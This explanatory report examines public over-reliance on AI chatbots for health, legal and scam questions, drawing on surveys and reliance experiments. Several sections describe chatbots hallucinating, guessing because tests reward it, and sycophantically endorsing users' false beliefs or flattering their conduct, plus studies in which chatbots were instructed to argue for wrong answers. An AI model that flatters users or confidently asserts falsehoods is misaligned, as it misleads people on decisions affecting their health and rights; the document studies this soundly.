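# Public over-reliance on AI chatbots for health, legal and security questions, and how officials have responded to documented failures

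## What is over-reliance, and how can it be measured?

Over-reliance on an AI chatbot means acting on its answer when the answer is wrong. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok are conversational programs that run on large language models. People use them for recipes and birthday speeches, where a mistake does little harm, but they also ask whether chest pain can wait until Monday, whether a landlord's letter has legal force, and whether a caller is really from their bank. These questions are serious because a wrong answer can harm the asker's health, finances, liberty, legal rights or physical safety.

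Chatbot errors alone are little evidence of over-reliance, because doctors, leaflets and neighbours give wrong answers too. Over-reliance depends largely on what people do with a wrong answer and what they would have done without it. Researchers can measure this fairly exactly, though they developed most of their methods for machines simpler than chatbots.

### Why a fluent answer can be wrong

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far, and the program uses these probabilities to build its reply one piece at a time. Developers obtain the probabilities by training the model on a very large amount of text, then train it further to give answers that people rate highly. In *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) describe two other parts of the usual product, a hidden set of instructions at the start of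 every conversation and a search step that fetches matching web pages for the model to draw on. This process does not guarantee that a fluent answer is true.

A hallucination is a fluent but made-up statement by a chatbot, such as a citation of a court case that does not exist. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In May 2025 they asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Over three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

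Part of their explanation is statistical. A model can learn the patterns in spelling, but birthdays follow no pattern, so a birthday that appears only once in the training text gives the model very little to learn from. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, one should expect a model fresh from its initial training to make up at least 20% of the birthdays it gives. The rest of their explanation is that most tests of language models award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so developers who tune their models to do well on such tests end up with models that guess.

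*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination across all possible inputs. This matters less in practice than it sounds, because a patient wants to know whether one answer about one drug is right. Web search should help with such questions, but Sadeddine and colleagues point out that chatbots that search can still attribute invented claims to real sources, or invent the source. Chatbots also give many wrong answers that are not hallucinations, as when they repeat a popular misconception or reason badly from true facts.

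A chatbot can also go wrong by agreeing with a user's mistake. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) defines its factual form as endorsing a claim the model would otherwise recognise as false, because the user appears to believe it. Researchers can test for this by giving a model the same case twice, once neutrally and once with a hint at a wrong diagnosis, and counting how often it switches from the right answer to the hinted one. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* uses this design. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment on medical and mathematical questions, in which models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed.

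A broader kind of sycophancy is approving of the user's conduct. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did. Participants trusted the flattering models more and were more willing to use them again, which gives companies an incentive to keep models flattering. In a health care example from *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, a patient with an irrational fear asks whether a door handle could have given him HIV, and the chatbot lists remote possibilities in a soothing tone instead of contradicting the fear.

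It remains unclear how far sycophancy can be cured. In *When Helpfulness Backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave five models requests that rested on a false distinction between equivalent drugs. The models complied up to 100% of the time, but after changes to the prompts and some extra training they rejected nearly all such requests. This is a good result, but for one narrow type of request. A more general fix may also make models less responsive to correct information. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* reports that interfering with the internal mechanism reduced sycophancy but also reduced the model's uptake of corrections from reliable sources. A chatbot that never gave way to its users would be a poor adviser too, since they sometimes know things it does not, such as their allergies.

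### What counts as over-reliance

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) treats reliance as a behaviour, distinct from any feeling or attitude, and most later work agrees. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Someone who cancels her appointment because a chatbot wrongly described her rash as harmless has over-relied, while someone who stays at home despite correct advice to go to hospital that night has under-relied. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, found that under-reliance gets less attention from researchers. It ought to get more, because a campaign that frightened everyone away from chatbots would end over-reliance but might still leave the public worse informed.

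Frequent use is therefore not the same as over-reliance. Someone who consults a chatbot daily may never over-rely on it if they check each answer with a pharmacist, while someone who asks a single question and stops taking their tablets because of the reply has over-relied on it.

Trust differs from reliance in being an attitude, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of someone who follows a bank adviser they don't trust because the advice still looks like the best option. Someone can also trust an adviser in general but reject a particular piece of advice. Trust and reliance are only loosely related. In the experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425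 with how often they followed its recommendations, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A poll that finds high trust in chatbots is some evidence about reliance, but weak evidence about over-reliance.

Over-reliance is also distinct from dependence. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats over-reliance as a failure of judgement in a single instance, and overdependence as a lasting habit of letting the system replace one's own thinking. Emotional dependence, where a person relies on a chatbot for company or comfort, is different from both. A lonely person may talk to a chatbot every night without acting on anything false it says. These conditions can reinforce each other, but evidence of one is not evidence of another.

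### The two-step experiment

When a person consults a chatbot and ends up with a wrong answer, the chatbot may have misled her, or she may have been wrong already. Researchers need to know what she thought beforehand to tell which, so in the standard experiment participants answer a question alone, see the advice, and then answer again.

Schemmer and colleagues ran it with 200 people recruited online. Each participant read 16 hotel reviews and judged whether each was genuine or fake, saw a computer's verdict (this was a simple classifier, not a chatbot), and could then revise the judgement. From the answers they calculated two ratios. The first is relative AI reliance, or RAIR:

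RAIR = (wrong at first, got correct advice, and adopted it) ÷ (wrong at first and got correct advice)

The second is relative self-reliance, or RSR:

RSR = (right at first, got wrong advice, and kept their own answer) ÷ (right at first and got wrong advice)

Both run from 0 to 1, and a perfectly discerning person would score 1 on each. A low RAIR suggests under-reliance, and a low RSR suggests over-reliance. Studies need both measures because a change that makes people more persuadable can raise RAIR while lowering RSR. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced a higher RAIR than explanations that only pointed to features of the case, and a lower RSR than no explanation.

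In a hypothetical example, 200 people answer a yes-or-no question about their health and then consult a chatbot, which gives correct advice to 160 of them and wrong advice to the other 40.

| Advice | First answer | People | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Right | 100 | 100 |
| Correct | Wrong | 60 | 48 |
| Wrong | Right | 25 | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 15 | 0 |

RAIR is 48 out of 60, or 80%. RSR is 10 out of 25, or 40%, so 15 of those 25 people gave up a correct answer because of the chatbot, which is a large amount of over-reliance. Yet accuracy across all 200 people rises from 62.5% (125 correct) to 79% (158 correct). People can therefore over-rely on a chatbot and still benefit from it overall. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, rightly complain that researchers too often conflate reliance with decision quality.

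The benefit depends heavily on the chatbot's accuracy. If the two ratios and people's starting accuracy stay the same, and the chatbot gets a share *p* of answers right, advice adds 30 × *p* percentage points of accuracy and removes 37.5 × (1 − *p*). The group's accuracy therefore rises when *p* is above about 56% and falls when it is below, even though people respond to advice in the same way. In the hotel experiment, the organisers picked the reviews so that half the verdicts were wrong. Without explanations, participants resisted wrong advice fairly well (RSR 72%) but took up little of the correct advice (RAIR 30%), and their accuracy slipped from 55.5% to 53.9%.

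Accuracy also gives every error the same weight. If the 48 people who gained were spared a needless trip to the pharmacy, and the 15 who lost delayed treatment for a stroke, the harm would far outweigh the benefit.

The 15 people in the bottom row were wrong, received wrong advice and stayed wrong. They acted on a wrong answer, so they over-relied in the ordinary sense. But RSR leaves them out, because Schemmer and colleagues exclude every case in which the advice merely confirms what the person already thought. This is reasonable, since nobody can tell from such a case whether the advice had any effect. For chatbots, however, the exclusion is a problem because it misses sycophancy, in which a chatbot endorses a user's mistaken belief.

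Researchers disagree about whether to count people who were already wrong before they saw the advice. Raees and Papangelis set out several competing definitions, which give very different rates for the same set of people. The traditional definition counts any wrong final answer after wrong advice, which gives 30 out of 40, or 75%. Schemmer's approach counts only people who started with the right answer and switched to the wrong one, which gives 15 out of 25, or 60%. A third formula divides the same 15 by the 85 people whose first answer differed from the advice and gives about 18%.

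There is also dispute over whether such a rate is excessive. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists three tests in current use, and a headline figure for over-reliance means little unless the reader knows which definition produced it. Under the first test, people over-rely if they accept advice more often than it is correct. The 200 people in the invented example fail, since 89% of them end up agreeing with a chatbot that is right 80% of the time. Under the second, people over-rely if they accept wrong advice more readily than correct advice. The 200 pass, because they accept wrong advice 75% of the time and correct advice 92.5% of the time. Under the third, people over-rely if wrong advice changes right first answers at a higher rate than correct advice changes wrong ones. The 200 pass again. Of those who were right at first and then received wrong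 advice, 60% switched, compared with 80% of those who were wrong at first and then received correct advice.

This design also has limits. People at home seldom write down an answer before they ask, and Schoeffer and colleagues note that doing so may anchor them to their first guess, which would make the experiment understate how much advice sways them. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or online workers, and seven used a simulated AI. The use of lay people matters less here, because the public that consults chatbots is mostly lay. The low stakes are a bigger worry. For example, a participant who misjudged a hotel review lost a bonus of only 12 cents.

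Reliance is harder to measure in a conversation than in the hotel experiment. A chatbot's reply may be half right, and a user may follow one paragraph and ignore the next. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that influence can build up over a dozen exchanges, with no single moment of decision. They suggest judging reliance by whether the person got what she needed, checking days or weeks later if necessary. This seems right for serious questions, but it is far more expensive.

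### What each kind of evidence can show

No single kind of evidence is enough to estimate how much harm over-reliance does across a whole population. Researchers would need to know how many serious questions people ask chatbots, what share of the answers are wrong, how often people act on the wrong ones, and how often harm results. They would then have to subtract the harm that the same people would have suffered with a search engine or no advice at all.

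Surveys can measure how many people ask chatbots about health or legal problems and how many say they acted on the reply, but not how many acted on a wrong reply, because people don't report errors they never noticed. Experiments can measure how often advice causes people to change their minds, but only for the chosen participants and questions. When the researchers also decide how much of the advice is wrong, as they did with the hotel reviews, the results don't measure how often chatbots err in ordinary life.

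Case reports can show that a harm is possible and how it came about, but not how common it is. *When the market asks no price* cites a clinician who reported 12 hospitalisations in a single year in connection with chatbot-related psychotic episodes. Nobody knows how many users those patients were drawn from, and some of them might have fallen ill anyway. Incident databases collect such cases, but their totals rise with press attention as well as with harm. They also miss almost all under-reliance, because people who ignore good advice from a chatbot rarely make the news.

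Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the known harms are often isolated cases, and attribute this partly to a lack of suitable measures. That lack is a fair reason not to find the limited evidence of harm reassuring, but it doesn't show that harm is common.

### Four kinds of official response

A documented failure is a wrong or harmful chatbot answer that someone has recorded in a study, news report, court document or incident database. An official response is what a public body does about it. There are four kinds of official response, which differ in how much they require of anyone.

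- **Warning:** an official body points out a danger and compels nobody. An advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration, for example, named sycophancy as a risk of generative AI devices for mental health, as *When the market asks no price* records.
- **Inquiry:** an authority uses its powers to find out what happened, as when a consumer regulator orders a company to hand over its records of complaints.
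- **Rule:** a legislature or agency sets a requirement for the future, such as a ban on chatbots that present themselves as licensed doctors.
- **Enforcement:** an authority applies a requirement to a particular party, as when a judge fines a lawyer for filing cases that a chatbot made up.

A company's correction of its own chatbot is a private response, not an official one. A lawsuit by a bereaved family is also private, and counts as an official response only once a court rules on it.

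## How many people ask chatbots serious questions, and why?

About a third of American adults have asked an AI chatbot about their health. Several US surveys from 2025 and 2026 produced figures close to this, though they define use so differently that the agreement is partly coincidence. Pollsters have asked much less about chatbot use for other serious questions. The JUSTICE survey covers legal use, and more people are bringing lawsuits without a lawyer, but the survey evidence on scams and security is poor.

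### Why the surveys give different figures

The most detailed recent survey is by the Pew Research Center (2026), a non-partisan research organisation in Washington, which questioned 3,488 US adults between 22 and 28 June 2026. It first asked everyone, "Do you ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot?", and 51% said yes. It then asked those who said yes whether they ever used chatbots for eight "health and medical reasons". Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, report that 34% of all adults chose at least one of the eight, and that 25% used chatbots to work out what was causing symptoms. That 25% of all adults equals 50% of chatbot users, so reported figures can differ depending on which group they describe.

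KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 adults in late February and early March 2026. In the previous year, 29% had asked an AI tool or chatbot for information or advice about their physical health and 16% about their mental health, and 32% had done at least one of these.

In May KFF asked 2,480 adults a different question: "How often, if at all, do you use" AI tools or chatbots "to find health information and advice?" In KFF (2026), 29% said they used them at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. Another 31% answered "occasionally", and 41% said never. If occasional users count, about 59% of adults use AI for health, nearly double what KFF had found a few months before. Habits are unlikely to have changed that much in one spring. People who had once asked about a headache probably answered "occasionally", though they would not otherwise have thought of themselves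 as users.

Pew's own surveys show a similar effect. Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* reports that 22% of 5,111 adults surveyed in October 2025 got health information from chatbots at least sometimes. EMARKETER's *Consumers are skipping AI chatbots for health advice* reports that 59% in that survey said they never did, which leaves about 41% who did so at least rarely. Eight months later, a Pew question listing eight reasons for using chatbots produced a lower figure, 34%, even though chatbots had become more popular.

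Three other US surveys used different definitions. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports that 25% of more than 5,500 adults had used AI for health information or advice, based on a survey run between October and December 2025 by the polling firm Gallup and West Health, a group of non-profit health organisations. *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (Swenson and Sanders, 2026) says this figure covers use in the past 30 days. Rock Health's *The tortoise and the hare of care*, an online survey of 8,000 adults from December 2025, found that 32% had ever turned to a chatbot for health information, up from 16% a year earlier. Rock Health is a venture firm that invests in digital health, so it has an interest in a growing market, but its figure fits the others. In July 2026, the polling company YouGov asked 2,494 adults where they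 had turned first for health information in the last three months, and only 8% named an AI tool.

| What counted as use | Survey | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|
| At least "occasionally" | KFF, May 2026 | 59% |
| Ever, for one of eight reasons | Kikuchi and colleagues, June 2026 | 34% |
| Ever, for one of four purposes | Rock Health, December 2025 | 32% |
| In the past year | KFF, February–March 2026 | 32% |
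| At least monthly | KFF, May 2026 | 29% |
| In the past 30 days | Raynes and Maese, October–December 2025 | 25% |
| At least "sometimes" | Pew Research Center, October 2025 | 22% |
| As the first source, last three months | YouGov, July 2026 | 8% |

The figures also depend on what people count as AI. West Health-Gallup's *Types of AI tools used for health-related information (last 30 days)* gave respondents a list ranging from ChatGPT to smartwatches, fitness apps and the summaries above search results. Raynes and Maese report that 61% of recent users had used a general-purpose chatbot, so perhaps 15% of adults had asked one for health information in that month. Surveys also miss some AI use. KFF reports that 68% of adults had looked for health information with a search engine in the past year, and many of them will have read an AI summary without thinking of it as AI.

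More adults are asking AI about health, and most of the growth is in occasional use. Between KFF's 2024 and 2026 polls, the share asking every day barely changed, from 6% to 7%, while weekly users rose from 7% to 13% and occasional users from 19% to 31%.

Some health questions are also less serious than others. Bad advice about protein shakes, for example, is rarely dangerous, and nutrition or exercise was the most common topic among recent users in the Gallup survey (59%), followed by physical symptoms (58%) and medication side effects (46%). A better guide to serious use is the share of people who ask a chatbot to help them decide whether to see a doctor, which is a form of triage (deciding how urgently a person needs care). Pew found that 15% of adults do this, and KFF found that 16% had done so in the past year. So perhaps one in six American adults has asked a chatbot the kind of question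 where false reassurance does the most damage.

### Who asks, and why

Speed is the reason people give most often. In KFF's March poll, 65% of people who had used AI for health said a major reason was wanting quick or immediate information. Other major reasons included wanting to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional (41%), feeling more comfortable looking in private (36%), receiving test results before they could discuss them with anyone (28%), being unable to afford a professional (19%), and having no regular professional or no appointment (18%). Pew's respondents gave similar reasons. Of all adults, 28% use chatbots to get health information quickly, 22% because it costs little or nothing, and 18% for matters they are uncomfortable talking about.

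Far fewer of the users KFF surveyed, 18%, said a major reason for turning to a chatbot was that its information was as reliable as a professional's, although 65% called this at least a minor reason. Most of the appeal seems to be availability. Swenson and Sanders spoke to Rakesia Wilson, an assistant principal in Alabama who sometimes works 70 hours a week and uses chatbots to decide whether an ailment justifies time off for an appointment. Tiffany Davis, in Texas, consults ChatGPT about side effects of her weight-loss injections and told them, "It'll let me know if something's serious or not." Both women use chatbots to judge whether a problem needs medical attention, and Davis's phrasing suggests she expects the answer to be correct.

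Younger adults are much more likely than older ones to use chatbots for health. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 44% of people under 30 did so, compared with 17% of those aged 65 and over, although older people generally have more illness. Rock Health, however, found slightly higher use among millennials (48%) than among the younger adults of Generation Z (45%). Pew also found differences by race, with use at 56% among Asian adults (English speakers only), 39% among Hispanic adults, 35% among Black adults and 29% among White adults. Use differs more by attitude toward AI than by age or race. Among people who are more excited than concerned about AI, 60% use chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those who are more concerned than excited.

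The surveys disagree about whether the use of chatbots for health varies with income and education. Pew found that 44% of college graduates had used them this way, compared with 23% of people with no education beyond high school, and 48% of upper-income adults, compared with 28% of lower-income ones. Rock Health found no meaningful difference by income or education. KFF (2026) reported use of about three in ten across income and education groups, though its summary also describes AI use as more common among people with higher incomes and more education. Pew's and KFF's results may differ partly because Pew counts anyone who has ever used a chatbot for health while KFF counts monthly users, and graduates may be more likely to have tried a chatbot without going back to it regularly. Together, the surveys suggest only that better-off people use chatbots for health at least as much as poorer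 people do.

But rich and poor users often ask for different reasons. In KFF's March poll, 32% of users with household incomes below $40,000 said the cost of seeing a professional was a major reason, compared with 19% of all users. Reasons also differed by age, with 38% of users under 30 citing no regular professional or no appointment, but only 6% of those aged 50 and over. Raynes and Maese found that 32% of users in households earning less than $24,000 a year had turned to AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of users in households earning $180,000 or more.

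Access to a doctor matters for over-reliance, because a well-paid graduate who has one can ask a chatbot on Sunday and check the answer on Monday. A person with no doctor has less chance of catching a mistake, but also more to gain from a correct answer, since the alternative may be a search engine or nothing. A chatbot with the same error rate for everyone could therefore do both more good and more harm among people who lack care, and a national average would not show this difference.

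Some people in Britain use chatbots instead of seeing a general practitioner (GP), even though the National Health Service (NHS) charges nothing for a visit. King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) surveyed 2,093 UK adults with the polling firm Focaldata, through online panels, between 24 and 30 March 2026. It found that 15% of the public had used a chatbot for health advice "instead of contacting a GP or other NHS service", while 25% had used one as well as contacting a service. When users picked their top three reasons, 46% chose convenience, 45% curiosity and 39% uncertainty about whether a concern was serious enough for a GP. A quarter said they had been waiting too long for NHS services, and 11% mentioned the cost of private care. Some British users seem to turn to chatbots because of waiting times, as some Americans do because of medical bills.

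### What people do after they ask

Whether people follow up with a professional is a better measure of reliance than whether they use a chatbot, because a professional can correct the chatbot's answer. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) found that 42% of those who had asked AI about their physical health did not follow up with a doctor or other professional. For mental health, the figure was 58%. Among all adults, about 12% asked about their physical health within a year and never followed up, and about 9% did the same for their mental health. Among all adults under 30, 21% had asked AI about a physical problem without following up, about twice the share among older people.

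These figures don't measure over-reliance. A man who stays at home because a chatbot correctly told him his cold would pass has not followed up, but he has done the right thing. Another man may distrust the answer but be unable to get an appointment, in which case the chatbot had no influence. Following up doesn't prove that a patient was safe either, because "later" might mean three weeks later, after the patient has already stopped taking a drug.

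Two surveys asked whether a chatbot's advice had led people to forgo professional care. Raynes and Maese report that 14% of recent users had skipped a visit to a professional in the past 30 days because of AI information or advice. They project this to 14 million adults, but that doesn't fit their other figures. West Health (2026) equates the one in four adults who use AI for health with 66 million people, and 14% of 66 million is about 9 million. In the King's College London survey, 21% of people who had used AI for health, or about 9% of everyone surveyed, said they had at some time "decided against seeking professional healthcare advice because of something an AI chatbot said". Because the British question has no time limit and the American one covers only 30 days, comparing the 14% and 21% figures reveals little about how the two countries differ.

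These answers don't show how many of the skipped visits were mistakes. The King's College London researchers say that some cases will have been too minor to need a doctor, but that nobody can tell which without clinical oversight. In the Gallup survey, 19% of users thought AI had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures. Some of them were surely right, and doctors and insurers would like to see more of this benefit.

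Chatbots also encourage people to seek professional advice, and 76% of users in the British survey said one had done so at some point. In Rock Health's survey, 40% of users had consulted a doctor, nurse or other professional after using a chatbot, while 42% had searched for more information elsewhere. People who use chatbots for health also reported using more of every kind of medical care than other people, although their self-reported health was about the same. These findings suggest that chatbots are not generally replacing doctors, though they may be for a minority of users.

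Rock Health also found that 18% of users had adjusted their medication after consulting a chatbot. If the survey is representative, that is nearly 6% of all adults. A wrong change of dose can do harm within days, before any check-up. But Rock Health does not report how many of these people spoke to a doctor or pharmacist first. The 18% presumably includes patients who learned from a chatbot that two of their pills interact and then asked their doctor to change one.

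### Helpful, convenient and not very accurate

Most people who ask chatbots about health are at least somewhat satisfied with the answers. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 47% of them called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and 5% not too or not at all helpful. KFF found that 92% of people who had asked about physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the quality of the replies, though 19% were very satisfied.

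People who get health information from chatbots are more likely to rate it highly for convenience than for accuracy. In Pew's October 2025 survey, 48% of them called the information highly convenient to get and 41% called it highly easy to understand, but only 18% called it highly accurate, and 23% said it was not too accurate or not at all accurate. Among people who got information from health care providers, 65% rated it highly accurate. Of those who often got health information from chatbots, 45% rated it highly accurate, compared with 13% of those who did so sometimes or rarely. Either experience builds confidence or confident people come back more often, and a single survey can't show which.

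Estimates of trust vary widely. KFF found that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of people who had not. In Gallup's survey, Raynes and Maese found that 33% of recent users trusted its accuracy, including 4% who trusted it strongly, while 34% distrusted it. The answer options probably explain much of the difference. Gallup offered a neutral answer, which a third of users chose, and some of them might well have chosen "a fair amount" in KFF's survey.

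Many people therefore act on advice they do not fully trust. This can be sensible, since a free answer of middling accuracy may be better than a guess, and an explanation of a blood test can help a reader who does not take every sentence as true. But some people who think poorly of chatbots still don't check what they are told. F-Secure (2026), a Finnish company that sells security software, surveyed 1,500 people in the United States and Britain and found that 35.5% of chatbot users rarely or never check a response that sounds confident. Yet 89.5% thought they were responsible for checking.

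Many users also believe they can spot a false answer. In KFF's May 2026 poll, 56% of adults were at least somewhat confident that they could tell true health information from false when it came from AI. Among those who used AI at least monthly, the figure was 69%. Presiado, Montero and colleagues (2024) found that 56% of adults were *not* confident that they could tell true information from false when it came from chatbots. Their question wasn't limited to health, so the apparent reversal may partly reflect the wording.

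In the Gallup survey, 11% said AI had recommended something they thought was unsafe, though that figure leaves out anyone who received unsafe advice and believed it.

### Scams and security

Surveys on security questions are fewer and weaker, and most of the available figures come from companies with a product to sell. OpenAI's *Scam-Spotting and Stopping* estimates that people worldwide send ChatGPT about 15 million messages a month asking it to check a possible scam. This figure counts messages rather than people, so someone who sends six messages is counted six times. OpenAI also cites a poll of 1,034 US adults by the firm TrueDot, in which 36% had used AI to help spot a scam. Among older Americans, only 16% had done so, although 78% were concerned about falling for a scam, compared with 68% of adults overall. Some respondents may have counted a spam filter as AI, which would make 36%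 too high as an estimate of chatbot use.

F-Secure's *Consumers Don't Fully Trust AI* (2026) gives a similar figure, 43%, but this is the share of consumers who would use AI for help with cyber security, not the share who have. In the same survey, 80% were worried about using AI tools at all. Neither these figures nor TrueDot's show what people did with the answer, such as whether they paid the caller or hung up, so they can't be compared with KFF's figures on follow-up.

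Emergencies are even harder to identify. Pew and KFF both asked whether people use chatbots to decide whether to see a doctor, but someone with a sore throat and someone with crushing chest pain could both answer yes.

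## Do people notice when a chatbot is wrong?

People notice some of a chatbot's mistakes, but in several experiments participants accepted more than half of the wrong answers they received. Experiments can detect errors that surveys miss because the researchers know which answers are wrong, and often plant them. But participants mostly answer puzzles or quiz questions for a few cents or nothing, and a person worried about a lump may read a reply more carefully.

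### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a defined task, such as a sum to a calculator, but still directs the reasoning.

The researchers ran three experiments with 1,372 participants and registered their predictions in advance. Everyone tried to solve seven short puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting wrong answer comes to mind first. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

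In Study 1, 359 people worked on puzzles in a university laboratory, 121 of them alone and 238 with an optional chatbot beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short and confident explanation. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with a chatbot solved 71.0% when its answer was correct and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. They opened the chat on only about half of the puzzles, but when they did, they followed 92.7% of the correct answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones.

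Across all three experiments, people who opened the chat followed 73.2% of the wrong answers. This is lower than in Study 1, mainly because one group in Study 3 earned money for correct answers and learned at once whether each answer was right. That group followed 57.9% of wrong answers, while unpaid participants in the same experiment followed about 80%, as in Study 1. The overall and Study 1 rates exclude people who ignored the chatbot. Including them, participants in Study 1 followed wrong advice on about 42% of the puzzles where the chatbot's answer was, or would have been, wrong.

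Even 42% overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach unaided. Shaw and Nave did not record a first answer before each consultation, so relative self-reliance (RSR) can only be estimated roughly from their data. At most 20% of the people who opened the chat and got a wrong answer solved the puzzle. If 46% of them would have solved it without the chatbot, like the people working alone, wrong advice led more than half of those people to miss it. The true share may be lower, since people who enjoy effortful thinking used the chat less, and those who used it may already have been weaker at puzzles.

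The word "surrender" is also partly a guess about what people were thinking. Shaw and Nave count every accepted wrong answer as surrender, even if the person thought hard, reached the same tempting answer independently and then found that the chatbot agreed.

People with access to the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for people working alone, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Correct advice raised accuracy by 25 percentage points, and wrong advice lowered it by 14. On these figures, access raises overall accuracy when the chatbot is right more than about 36% of the time.

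But people's confidence rose by more than their accuracy. People with a chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those without one. Chatbot users who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. In Study 3, which measured confidence on each puzzle, people were about as confident after wrong advice as after correct advice. This matters for serious questions because people who feel sure of an answer have little reason to check it, for example with a pharmacist.

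In Study 1, people were more likely to follow wrong answers if they trusted AI more, and less likely if they did better on a two-minute reasoning test.

These experiments are weak evidence of how often people follow wrong advice in daily life. The puzzles were designed to mislead, mistakes had almost no consequences, and the chatbot was wrong far more often than a real one. The high error rate could bias the results in either direction, since users of a more accurate chatbot would see fewer errors but have less reason to look for them. In Dolan's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (2026), Shaw calls the experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" and says that he and Nave want to study medical and legal settings next. The participants may also have behaved reasonably, since they did not know that anyone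 had tampered with the chatbot. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an account of the research from Shaw and Nave's own business school, accepts that deferring to AI can be rational in tasks where it is more accurate than people.

### Money and feedback

Study 3 tested whether people take more care when they have a reason to. Half of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other half, and accepted slightly more of its correct ones. So they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. They still did worse with wrong advice than with no chatbot, solving 45.5% of the puzzles compared with 64.2%.

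This experiment can't separate the effect of money from that of feedback, but two others tested them one at a time.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that their chatbot nearly always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. In the first of five experiments, people declined 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could consult it. In an experiment that also measured confidence, access to AI raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 and cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%.

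Some participants in that experiment gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. They consulted the chatbot a little less, and their share of correct answers rose from 10% to 17%, still well below what people managed without it. When a later experiment reminded people of the stakes before every question, those with AI declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%, while those without it declined 41%. For serious questions, the reluctance of people with AI to decline may be the more worrying result, because people often see a doctor or a solicitor when they realise they don't know the answer.

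Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied the feedback. Their participants, who were undergraduates in the first three experiments, answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer, true or false. In the third experiment, with 420 students, the chatbot was right in all of the first four conversations for some students and wrong in all four for others. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against a correct answer that the student felt very sure of. The table shows how many students then gave up that answer.

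| Chatbot's record in the first four conversations | With feedback after each one | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students who had seen the chatbot fail four times mostly ignored it. Without feedback, its record made no reliable difference (the gap between 38% and 48% could be chance), so students still followed a chatbot that had never been right. Among students whom feedback had taught to trust the chatbot, 67% followed it into an error on a question they had already answered correctly. This is also worrying, because a good commercial chatbot is usually right and occasionally wrong.

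The setting exaggerates the danger in one respect, because commercial chatbots are not instructed to argue for falsehoods. Much of the persuasion came from the conversation itself. In the last round, 42% of students changed their minds after a conversation, compared with 17% after a one-line message stating the wrong answer.

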